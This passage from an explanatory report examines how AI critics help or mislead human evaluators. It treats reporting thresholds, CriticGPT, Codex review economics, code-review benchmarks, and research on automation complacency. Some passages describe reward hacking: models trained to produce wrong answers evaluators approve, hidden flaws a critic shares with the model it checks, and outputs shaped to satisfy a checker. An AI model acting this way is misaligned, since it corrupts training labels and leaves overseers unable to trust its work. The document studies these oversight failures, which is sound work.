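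Reviewers at AAAI-26 also seem to have been hard to persuade. Only 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. This resistance would be useful if many of the AI's criticisms were false, but 46.6% of reviewers agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching. At least some reviewers appear to have given little weight to the AI's valid criticisms as well as its false ones.

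## Setting how readily the critic reports a flaw, and what each error costs

A critic that reported only its highest-confidence flaws would give evaluators fewer false flags to accept, but it would also leave more real flaws unflagged. Developers have to set the confidence threshold based on how much harm each error does, and a missed flaw is not equally harmful in a programmer's code review and in the labels used to train a model.

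### Why catching more flaws brings more false flags

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a detector tells signals from noise and how much evidence it needs before it reports a signal. A critic can be modelled as giving every possible flaw in a batch of answers a suspicion score and flagging those above a cut-off. Real flaws tend to score higher than false ones, but the scores overlap because some real flaws look harmless and some correct passages look wrong. With a lower cut-off, the critic therefore flags more real flaws and more false ones.

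Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible flaws are real. Their scores follow a bell curve centered on 2, and the scores of the other 900 follow one centered on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Cut-off | Real flaws flagged | Real flaws unflagged | False flags | Precision | Chance that a flag right at the cut-off is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 31 | 69 | 6 | 85% | 69% |
| 2.0 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 71% | 45% |
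| 1.5 | 69 | 31 | 60 | 53% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 84 | 16 | 143 | 37% | 10% |

Each further reduction in the cut-off adds more false flags for each additional real flaw caught. Lowering it from 2.5 to 2.0 adds more real flaws than false flags, but lowering it from 1.5 to 1.0 adds 15 real flaws and 83 false flags. With a better critic, the scores for real flaws would overlap less with the scores for non-flaws. If real flaws scored 3 on average instead of 2, a cut-off of 2.0 would catch 84 of them with the same 20 false flags.

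Recall alone is therefore a poor measure of a critic's ability. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had AI auditors read short Python programs that passed their visible tests, though some failed hidden ones. The auditors marked each finding either as serious enough to block the program or as advice. Over eight readings, one model raised a blocking finding on about 4% of the defective programs and 3% of the correct ones. Counting advice from the same readings as well raised these rates to 59% and 34%. This model caught far fewer defects than a weaker one when only blocking findings counted, but far more when advice was included.

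Instructions can also make a critic report flaws more readily. Telling the weaker auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the share of defective programs it flagged by 30.9 percentage points and the share of correct programs it wrongly flagged by 20.7 points.

Some changes reduce one error without increasing the other. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (2026) tests AI auditors on simulations of trading strategies, some with planted flaws. A prompt that took sound items into account cut one model's false positives on code from 20.8% to zero, and the model still caught every flaw. Perfect recall suggests that these flaws were easy to tell from sound work, in which case a critic could require more evidence before reporting a flaw without missing more of them. Three of the four models had perfect recall, but the shares of sound items they flagged differed by up to 79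 percentage points.

Precision can mislead in the opposite way. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) points out that a system that deletes its most doubtful flags will usually look more precise, but the precision figure doesn't show how many of the deleted flags marked real flaws.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues needed answers with known flaws. They paid contractors to edit code written by ChatGPT, insert subtle bugs, and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly.

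The same contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from AI models and one based on their own description of the bug. They rated each critique on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. The researchers fitted a reward model to the overall ratings and used it to train the critic, a model from the GPT-4 family.

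Inserted bugs made the ratings more reliable, because a contractor who knows about a bug can easily see whether a critique mentions it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. But training on inserted bugs also led CriticGPT not to mention many types of error that were rare among them, so evaluators who relied on it would have been most likely to miss flaws that the contractors had not thought to insert.

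Training also made the critic more cautious. On naturally occurring ChatGPT bugs, its critiques were more precise than ChatGPT's own but could be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to the caution and partly to training the critic with less computing power.

### A setting for the length of a critique

To make critiques more comprehensive without retraining, the researchers added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It forces the critic to start by quoting part of the answer (a "highlight"), so that the critic has to comment on that part. The critic writes four versions, and the reward model picks the best two. The software then removes the ending of each and forces another highlight, again with four versions of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, and the software selects the one with the highest value of

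reward model score + length modifier × number of highlights.

Suppose one critique has two highlights and a score of 1.0, and another has four highlights and a score of 0.6. With a modifier of 0.1 per highlight, their totals are 1.2 and 1.0, so the shorter critique is chosen. With a modifier of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.8, so the longer one is chosen. An extra highlight raises the total if it lowers the score by less than the modifier. Raising the modifier is much like lowering the cut-off for a flag, except that the reward model scores the whole critique and does not estimate the chance that each flag is right.

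The researchers tried four modifiers, which produced averages of two, three, four and five highlights. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more nitpicks and invented problems.

Evaluators working with CriticGPT did better than this trade-off would suggest. On the natural bugs, their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though more than those of unassisted people. No setting of the critic alone produced critiques as comprehensive with so few of either. This is probably because people have knowledge the critic lacks, so their decisions to keep or delete a flag add information, whereas the length modifier only changes how much the critic reports.

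McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

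The difference of 18 points does not isolate the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had criticised, which were probably worse than average. If the critic had criticised half of the answers, for example, the downgraded ones would have been 12% of the total. The researchers also do not report an independent check of the downgrades, some of which may have been commission errors. The result does show that critiques led people to change many ratings that developers would otherwise have used for training.

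A more comprehensive list of flaws does not guarantee a better verdict. In a more direct test of accuracy, contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, only one of which passed its tests, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running code. Critiques did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task, since they had generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution.

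McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between missed and invented bugs was best for training. To find out, they would have had to collect labels and train a model separately at each setting, which was too expensive.

### When a flag is worth raising

OpenAI later took a clearer position for a different use, the code reviewer in its programming assistant, Codex. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team put precision first and accepted somewhat lower recall, because people stop using a safeguard that is slow or noisy.

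Open-source maintainers have had this problem with AI-written bug reports. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the curl software project permanently closed its bug bounty programme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

Trębacz and colleagues want findings that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

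Write *p* for the chance that a flag is correct, *S* for the cost saved, *V* for the cost of verification and *F* for the damage from a false alarm. A flag is worth raising if *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* is greater than zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*S* + *F*) > *V* + *F*, so the critic should report a flaw when

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

The table applies this rule to three invented cases, with all costs in minutes of a programmer's time.

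| Possible flaw | Cost saved | Verification | False alarm | Report if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security hole | 3,000 | 10 | 20 | 1% |
| Ordinary bug | 120 | 10 | 20 | 21% |
| Inconsistent name | 15 | 5 | 20 | 71% |

A single threshold for all flaws would therefore be wasteful. A critic should mention even an unlikely security hole but keep quiet about trivial matters unless it is fairly sure. If verifying a flaw is more trouble than the flaw itself, the threshold is above 100% and the critic should never report it. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook. Good evidence lowers the threshold by making a flaw quicker to verify. If a failing test cut the time to verify an ordinary bug from ten minutes to two, the critic could report the bug at a 16% chance that it is real.

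The threshold applies to the least certain flag the critic reports. Most flags are more certain, so the critic's overall precision is higher than the threshold. In the signal detection example, a critic that reported every flaw with at least a 21% chance of being real would use a cut-off just under 1.5, and slightly more than half of its flags would be correct. A developer who mistook 21% for the target precision would keep lowering the cut-off long after new flags had started to do more harm than good.

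The formula alone does not justify putting precision first. With the losses assumed for an ordinary bug, the threshold is 21%, so the critic would report some flaws that are probably not real. High precision makes sense if false alarms are very damaging, for example because they drive programmers away from the tool. If the loss from each false alarm were 300 minutes instead of 20, the threshold would rise to 74%.

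OpenAI's results suggest that programmers value the reviewer's comments, but provide less evidence about the flaws it misses. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments, and more than 80% of reactions were positive. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer code changes later needed bug fixes, which is relevant to missed flaws, but they give no figures.

Giving GPT-5 access to the whole codebase and letting it run code helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Developers can still choose the balance between precision and recall for any given model by instructing it to report only the most critical and certain problems, to share as many findings as possible, or to do something in between.

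### How the critic's silence changes the value of a flag

The formula from Trębacz and colleagues values each flag separately, so it leaves out excess omission error. If evaluators search less because they trust the critic, they will miss more flaws, but the formula doesn't count these misses because the critic never flagged them. The paper does warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

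It is unclear which setting makes this problem worse. Evaluators may trust a precise critic too much, but checking a long list of flags may leave them less time to look for other flaws.

The formula can at least take account of what evaluators do with each flag. A correct flag helps only if the evaluator accepts it and would not have found the flaw anyway. A false flag distorts the label only if the evaluator endorses it. Let *a* be the chance that evaluators accept a correct flag, *u* the chance that they would find the flaw without it, and *c* their commission rate. If a missed flaw costs *M* and an endorsed false flag costs *W*, then *S* becomes (*a* − *u*)*M* and *F* becomes *cW*. The critic should report a flaw when

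*p* > (*V* + *cW*) / ((*a* − *u*)*M* + *cW*).

Suppose evaluators accept 90% of correct flags, would find 30% of the flaws without a flag, and endorse 40% of false flags. With *V* = 10, *M* = 200 and *W* = 100, the threshold is 50/160, or 31%. If evaluators endorsed only 10% of false flags, the threshold would fall to 20/130, or 15%. Evaluators who are good at rejecting false flags can therefore use a critic that reports more freely.

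If evaluators searched less and found only 10% of unflagged flaws, the threshold would fall from 31% to 25%, because each correct flag would prevent more misses. Over-reliance on the critic is therefore a reason to make it report more. But *u* may change when the critic reports more or less, so developers would need to measure it again at each setting.

### Precision and recall in 2026

Current code reviewers still miss many flaws and raise many doubtful ones. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, measured how programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, responded to AI reviews. They counted a comment as correct if the programmer then dealt with the issue, and defined recall as the share of the issues programmers dealt with that the tool had raised. These are some of their results for March and April 2026:

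| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 76.1% | 46.9% |
| Greptile | 72.8% | 37.4% |
| Codex | 67.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude | 59.1% | 45.8% |
| CodeRabbit | 55.4% | 49.9% |

Greptile and CodeRabbit show the usual trade-off, and Codex's low recall is consistent with OpenAI's policy. But Cubic did better than Greptile, Codex and Claude on both measures, so different cut-offs cannot explain all the differences. The tools also reviewed different projects, which makes close comparisons unreliable. Most of the researchers work for the company that maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it evaluates.

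A programmer may ignore a correct comment or act on a pointless one, so these figures are not quite precision and recall as defined earlier. In a separate check, experts judged that 60.7% of 150 comments from various tools identified real issues. The recall figures are probably too high, because a flaw that neither the tool nor the programmer noticed does not count as a miss.

Other tests give quite different figures. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark covering five programming languages, GPT-5.2 had 62.2% precision and 56.1% recall, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had 57.9% precision and 63.0% recall. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports 25–38% precision and 12–20% recall for its own review tool. Two versions of Claude Code reached 23–29% recall in the same test, but with only 7–8% precision. Much of the variation comes from what each benchmark counts as a real flaw, so a critic's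 figures are meaningful only when compared with those of other critics on the same test.

Asking AI critics to report more flaws has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues compared a standard prompt, which told AI reviewers to report only important findings, with one that asked for comprehensive reviews. They measured the share of bugs, among those people had found before the code was merged, that each reviewer caught in its first ten comments. With the comprehensive prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 2.7 to 4.4 comments per review, and its share of bugs caught rose from 71.5% to 78.4%. The newer Claude Opus 5 went from 5.8 to 9.3 comments, but its share rose only from 86.0% to 87.2%. The researchers did not measure how many of the additional comments were false. Even if all of them were correct, Opus 5's evaluators would have had 60% more comments to check for almost no gain in known bugs.

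In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5.2 to look again for bugs it had missed. It found 32.8% of known bugs, up from 27.0%, but the share of its comments that were useful fell from 83.6% to 66.1%. The same team repeated the comparison in *CR-Bench-v2* and found no trade-off, with detection rising from 28.9% to 33.0% and usefulness from 86.2% to 89.8%.

The later result did not depend on lenient grading, since usefulness also rose when the AI judge from the first study used stricter instructions. The reviews themselves probably differed, perhaps because the prompts changed. But such figures are uncertain. In the second study, one AI judge rated 95.5% of a set of GPT-5-mini comments useful, while another rated only 36.6% of the same set useful.

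### What each error does in training

When developers train a model on evaluators' scores, omission errors reward hidden flaws and commission errors penalise sound answers. Both kinds of error can affect every later answer the model gives, and the harm depends heavily on whether the errors follow a pattern.

Suppose a real flaw should lower an answer's score by two points and evaluators miss 20% of flaws. If they miss flaws at random, each kind of flaw still lowers the score by 1.6 points on average, and the model learns to avoid them all. But suppose 20% of flaws are of one kind, such as mishandled symbolic links, and evaluators always miss that kind and catch the rest. The omission rate is still 20%, but those flaws don't lower the score, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid them.

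Commission errors work similarly. If evaluators wrongly take two points from a random 20% of sound answers, every kind of sound answer loses 0.4 points on average, so the errors don't train the model to favour one kind over another. If evaluators instead penalise every function that returns an open file, as the critic did in the file-opening example, the model learns to close the file, which breaks the function.

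Random errors still do some harm, because they make the labels noisier and reduce the measured difference between good and bad answers. Developers can compensate by collecting more labels, but when an error is consistent, more labels only train the reward model to reproduce it more reliably.

Sharing a critic can make people's errors more consistent. People working alone often notice different flaws, as the low overlap between human reviewers of scientific papers suggests. When they all use the same critic, they see the same false flags and get no help with the flaws it misses. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could remove some human biases from labels but introduce new, consistent ones that make training worse.

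Adding more AI reviewers does not necessarily correct a shared mistake either. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some assigned to argue against the finding, all agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Training can also make omission errors more common. If an answer with a hidden flaw is easier to produce than a correct one and earns the same score, the model will tend to produce more such answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues saw a similar effect when training led their models to write wrong answers that evaluators were more likely to approve. An omission rate measured before training may therefore be lower than the rate afterwards.

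Commission errors are more likely to become rarer on their own. Once a model stops doing what attracts a false flag, the critic has fewer chances to raise it. The damage can still last, because the model has given up a sound practice and may have replaced it with a bad one that the critic misses.

These differences help explain why Trębacz and colleagues want a more sensitive checker for training than for human users. Automated checks in training are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and the team accepts that they may be over-sensitive. There is no programmer who has to verify each flag and might lose patience with the tool. The checker can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. If verification took no time and a false alarm wasted five minutes instead of 20, the threshold for the ordinary bug in the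 earlier table would fall from 21% to 4%.

An over-sensitive critic is safest when its false flags are scattered, but AI reviewers' false flags often cluster, as Zubeldia and colleagues found for comments about mathematics. A model can also learn to satisfy a checker in ways that make its work worse. Trębacz and colleagues mention overly cautious or stylised outputs as a risk, and warn that using one checker for both purposes could fail at both.

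Labelling with a critic's help falls between these two uses. A person still has to verify the flags and may endorse false ones, but the labels go into training, where a missed flaw can do much more damage than in a single program. In the adapted formula, raising the cost of a missed flaw from 200 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 31% to 8%. If the false flags are consistent enough for the model to learn bad habits from them, the cost of endorsing one also rises, and increasing it from 100 to 500 brings the threshold back up to 26%.

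## Which error dominates as critics improve

A better critic misses fewer flaws and raises fewer false flags, so evaluators should make fewer errors of both omission and commission. But one type may fall faster than the other, and evaluators may work differently as the critic improves.

### A simple count of both errors

Take a batch of answers with *F* real flaws and a critic with recall *r*. The critic leaves *F*(1 − *r*) flaws unflagged. If evaluators find an unflagged flaw with probability *u*, then

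omission errors = *F*(1 − *r*)(1 − *u*).

If the critic also raises *N* false flags, and *c* is again the commission rate, then

commission errors = *N* × *c*.

The table applies these formulas to three invented critics and a batch with 200 flaws. The two strong critics are about equally capable, but developers have instructed the cautious one to report only flaws it assigns high confidence and the thorough one to report almost anything suspicious.

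| | Weak critic | Strong, cautious critic | Strong, thorough critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Unflagged flaws | 120 | 40 | 10 |
| Chance that evaluators find an unflagged flaw | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Omission errors | 84 | 36 | 9 |
| False flags | 100 | 5 | 60 |
| Commission rate | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Commission errors | 40 | 4 | 30 |

With the weak critic, evaluators make about twice as many omission errors as commission errors. With the cautious critic, the ratio is nine to one, and with the thorough critic, commission errors are more than three times as common as omission errors. Which error dominates therefore depends at least as much on the critic's reporting threshold as on its ability.

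A critic's precision and recall together show whether it gives evaluators more chances to make errors of omission or errors of commission. If each correct flag reports a different flaw, both figures have the same numerator, the number of correct flags, so precision is higher than recall exactly when unflagged flaws outnumber false flags.

All five code reviewers in the CodeReviewBench figures for March and April 2026 had higher precision than recall. At 67.4% precision and 33.7% recall, Codex would correctly flag about 67 of 200 flaws, miss about 133 and raise about 33 false flags. Evaluators who endorsed every false flag would still make more omission than commission errors unless they found three quarters of the missed flaws themselves. In the OpenCodeReview test, by contrast, two versions of Claude Code had far lower precision than recall, so their false flags greatly outnumbered the flaws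 they missed.

These totals include errors that people would have made anyway. If evaluators without a critic would find 40% of the flaws the weak critic missed and 20% of those either strong critic missed, then the weak critic caused only 12 of the 84 omission errors, the cautious critic 4 of the 36, and the thorough critic 1 of the 9. If unassisted evaluators would not have made any of the false complaints on their own, the critics caused all of the commission errors. Counting only the errors the critics caused, or excess errors, commission errors outnumber omission errors with the weak and thorough critics and equal them with the cautious one. Developers need the totals to judge the quality of the labels and the excess to judge how the critic affected evaluators.

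### When a better critic leads to more missed flaws

In the table, evaluators find fewer of the unflagged flaws when the critic is strong. They may be searching less, or the remaining flaws may just be harder. Either way, the lower value of *u* offsets part of the gain in recall. To see when it offsets all of it, treat *u* as a function of *r* and differentiate:

change in omission errors per unit of recall = −*F*(1 − *u*) − *F*(1 − *r*)*u*′

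Here *u*′ is the change in *u* per unit of recall, which is negative if evaluators find fewer unflagged flaws as recall rises. Omission errors then increase with recall when

(1 − *r*)|*u*′| > 1 − *u*.

The left-hand side is the loss from flaws that the critic still does not flag and evaluators no longer find. The right-hand side is the gain from flaws that evaluators would have missed but the critic now flags.

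Adding a critic can increase omission errors when evaluators are good at the task. Suppose evaluators would find 80% of flaws with no critic, and their chance of finding an unflagged flaw falls steadily to zero as the critic's recall approaches 100%, so that *u* = 0.8(1 − *r*). Without a critic, they miss 40 of 200 flaws. With a critic whose recall is 37.5%, they miss about 63. The number returns to 40 only when recall reaches 75%, so any critic below that level increases omissions. If the same evaluators would find only half of the flaws on their own, as the developers did in the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, and *u* declined in the same way, omission errors would never rise.

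The damage is also limited because *u* cannot fall below zero. The weak critic and its evaluators together found 116 of the 200 flaws, or 58%. A new critic with recall above 58% would reduce omission errors even if evaluators never looked beyond its list, as long as they accepted its correct flags. Large improvements in recall are therefore fairly safe. The risk is greatest when a mediocre critic replaces careful unaided search, or when a slightly better critic makes evaluators much less careful.

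*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) contains a similar model. A recruiter gets a machine's opinion of a job candidate and can either follow it or spend effort to find out the truth. The effort is worthwhile only if the machine's opinion leaves enough doubt. Mistakes happen only when the machine is somewhere between useless and perfect, because the recruiter always makes the effort with a useless machine and doesn't need to with a perfect one. This result depends on Dell'Acqua's simplifying assumption that effort guarantees the right answer. Lijo's rational checker is on the boundary between gain and loss, missing as many flaws with the better critic as with the worse one.

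### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Whether *u* and *c* change this way depends on how people respond to an aid's alarms and to their absence. Researchers who study warning systems distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is not taking precautions as long as there is no alarm. In critique-assisted review, people comply by endorsing what the critic flags, which produces commission errors when a flag is false. They rely on the critic by not searching where it has flagged nothing, which produces omission errors when it has missed a flaw.

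In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students sorted items in a simulated production task with the help of a warning light. They partly adjusted to how accurate the warnings were, but kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. Such warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students had to judge. Evaluators may have the same difficulty, because a critic's comments often appear right beside the passage they criticise. They will probably still make some commission errors even when they know the critic is poor.

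Meyer later built the two responses into a general framework in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. In principle, evaluators should comply more with flags when the critic's precision is high, and rely more on the absence of a flag when unflagged passages seldom contain a flaw. If people kept these two responses separate, a critic's false flags would not affect how hard they searched for unflagged flaws.

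Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge. The researchers made the gauge hard to read, and students had to do mental arithmetic to tell whether it was outside its safe range. It went outside that range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of the 80 main trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid announced every failure but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

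| Share of trials in which students agreed with the aid | Aid with many false alarms | Aid with many misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | 93% | 100% |
| False alarm | 35% | none given |
| No alarm, and no failure | 92% | 82% |
| No alarm, although there was a failure | none | 5% |

Students overlooked 5% of the failures their aid missed, but accepted 35% of its false alarms. Students without an aid performed well enough that, without a bias towards either answer, they would have made each kind of error about 6% of the time. So the false alarms probably caused most of the commission errors, while the misses caused few or no additional omission errors. However, students who expected misses still reported a failure 18% of the time when the aid gave no alarm and nothing was wrong. Evaluators who expect a critic to miss flaws may likewise report flaws that don't exist.

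The two responses were also linked. Students with the false-alarm aid were worse at tracking the target even before an alarm sounded, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge when they could have relied on the aid. But students whose aid missed most failures responded to its alarms as quickly as those with a perfect aid. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, also found that false alarms changed what people did both with and without an alert, while misses did not change how they responded to alerts.

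With a critic, *u* therefore depends on precision as well as recall. If a cautious critic's flags are nearly always right, evaluators may also trust that whatever it leaves unflagged is correct. A thorough critic that raises many false flags may keep evaluators searching for errors themselves, unless checking the flags uses up their time. Both effects would widen the contrast in the first table, because evaluators would make even more omission errors with the cautious critic and fewer with the thorough one.

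The low omission rate in this experiment is weak evidence that omissions are rare in ordinary reviews. The students knew that their aid missed failures, and after every trial the screen showed whether they had been right. Evaluators rarely know a critic's recall and seldom learn what they overlooked. In Skitka's cockpit study, where the aid announced 94% of events, students missed 41% of those it did not announce. The tasks in the two studies were too different for a direct comparison, but people plausibly overlook a larger share of an aid's misses when it rarely misses anything.

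### Whether people are less careful with a reliable aid

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided early evidence that people stop watching automation they are used to. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system's reliability varied.

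The difference was between steady and changing reliability, though, not between high and low, so it shows that consistent performance, rather than better performance, can make people inattentive. The effect also disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Evaluators have no separate task to distract them, but they may still be susceptible, since the medical students in the prescribing experiment made many errors without a competing task. Checking a critic's flags may itself compete with the search for unflagged flaws.

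A related trade-off appears when an aid takes over more of a task. Across 18 experiments, people with more automation did better on average while it worked, but worse when it failed and they had to take over. The harm was most likely when the automation selected an action as well as analysing information. By that distinction, a critic that only lists flaws is safer than one that also proposes a score. But these experiments varied how much the automation did, not how accurate it was, and people can more easily notice that an aid has stopped working than that it has missed a flaw.

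Dell'Acqua's experiment varied the AI's accuracy directly. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters worked without AI or with AI recommendations that were right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew roughly how good their AI was. Those with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI and followed its advice more often.

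The effect on their decisions is less clear. Recruiters with either imperfect AI did better on average than those without one, and recruiters with the perfect AI did best. Recruiters with the 75% AI did significantly better than those with the 85% AI only on a scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's regressions that recruiters made the right decision in 72.3% of cases without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI.

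Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions said that the better AI performed "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have mattered more than the AI's quality. The result was also barely statistically significant. Collins is more confident in the finding about time and effort.

Falling asleep only partly describes what went wrong. If recruiters with the 85% AI had always followed it, they would have made mistakes in 15% of cases, but by Collins's figures they made mistakes in 25.6%. At least 10.6 points, or about two fifths of their errors, must have come from overriding correct advice. The equivalent in critique-assisted review is rejecting a true flag, which the simple count above leaves out. An evaluator who rejects 10% of a strong critic's 160 correct flags misses 16 real flaws, a little under half the number lost to omission errors in the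 cautious case.

These experiments support the assumption that people put in less effort when an aid is better, but they do not show that the loss of effort usually outweighs the improvement. For Dell'Acqua's recruiters, the two roughly offset each other, since their accuracy stayed about the same when the AI was better.

### Why rare flaws are easy to miss

Better critics could also make people miss a larger share of the remaining flaws by making those flaws rare. If the 200 flaws in the first table were spread over 1,000 answers, with at most one in each, an unflagged flaw would appear in about one answer in eight with the weak critic, one in 25 with the cautious critic, and one in 100 with the thorough critic.

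As *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recounts, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images become far more likely to miss a target when it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Later researchers observed it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and found it hard to reduce.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

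A drop that steep could in theory satisfy the condition for rising omissions. In 100,000 searches, an item that appears in exactly 1% of them would appear 1,000 times, and players would miss 80. An item that appears in 0.15% would appear only 150 times, but players would miss about 110. But the true frequencies were further apart than these two limits, so the rarer items may well have caused fewer misses in total. They may also have been harder to recognise.

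It is uncertain how far this applies to reading. Part of the laboratory effect comes from people responding too quickly to an image, since observers who can correct their last response catch some of their mistakes. An evaluator who reads a long answer has more time to notice a problem. But *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, which would also affect reading. The study had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. Someone who has read 30 answers in a row without finding a problem that the critic didn't list could easily stop concentrating.

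### Flaws the critic cannot find or cannot explain

Omission errors may also persist because the critic and the model that wrote the answer tend to miss the same problems. If a model has not learned that a software function has a dangerous side effect, it may use the function in an answer and then fail to flag it as a critic. Making the model more capable removes some of these gaps, but the critic and the answering model still share the rest.

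OpenAI's Codex is an example, since the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on known bugs and found that it consistently caught a larger share in human-written code than in Codex's. Its recall also fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computing power for reasoning. Shared blind spots would explain this, but so would a difference in the bugs, which may be subtler in code from a model.

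The test probably understates the problem. It used bugs that an earlier version of the reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so it could not include a flaw that all of them overlooked. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clean way to measure whether the model learns to avoid its own checks. Instead, they compare how often programmers change their code in response to a comment. Programmers did so for 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on changes written by people, and the paper concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective. But the comparison covers only flaws that the reviewer reported, so it is weak evidence about the ones it missed.

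The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written by Codex, so almost two thirds got a clean review. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating such a review as a guarantee, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 200 of 1,000 changes have a serious flaw, and a reviewer flags half of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 80 of the sound ones. It gives clean reviews to 100 flawed changes and 720 sound ones, so 12% of its clean reviews are wrong. If it flags 80% of the flawed changes instead, the figure falls to about 5%. This is an improvement, but it may also make programmers feel that checking a change after a clean review is pointless.

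A critic can also fail to report a flaw that the underlying model has in some sense detected. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues (2022) had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose the better one in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers chose the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged how valid and severe each critique was, and the researchers chose the answer that fared better. If the estimates lead to better choices than the critiques, the model can detect flaws that it can't describe.

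On summaries, the models' estimates led to better choices than their critiques did, and the gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing ability. On artificial tasks with definite answers, the estimates were better for logic puzzles, while the critiques were better for addition and reading comprehension. The gap may have narrowed in larger models for most of these tasks, but for reading comprehension the trend went the other way. Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that critiques were catching up with what models could detect.

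This supports the case for omission errors, with some reservations. A model might estimate that a summary is flawed from superficial signs, such as a writing style it associates with careless authors, without detecting any particular flaw. The gap can also widen when the model writes convincing critiques of sound answers, so it partly measures false flags. More encouragingly, the same research found that larger models wrote better summaries, which were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. The researchers saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning, which developers now use routinely.

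### False flags that are harder to refute

The argument that commission errors will dominate starts from the fact that critics first stop raising the false flags that are easiest to refute. Suppose 80 of the weak critic's 100 false flags are easy to refute and evaluators endorse 30% of them, while the other 20 are hard to refute and evaluators endorse 80%. Evaluators then make 24 + 16 = 40 commission errors, or 40% of the false flags. If the cautious critic raises only five false flags, all hard to refute, the rate doubles to 80%, even though evaluators are no more gullible than before.

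Evaluators may also become less sceptical. The cautious critic raises 160 correct flags and five false ones, so only one flag in 33 is false. This makes false flags rare targets too, and someone who has confirmed 30 flags in a row may not examine the next one closely. This is an extrapolation, because the research on rare targets did not involve reading arguments.

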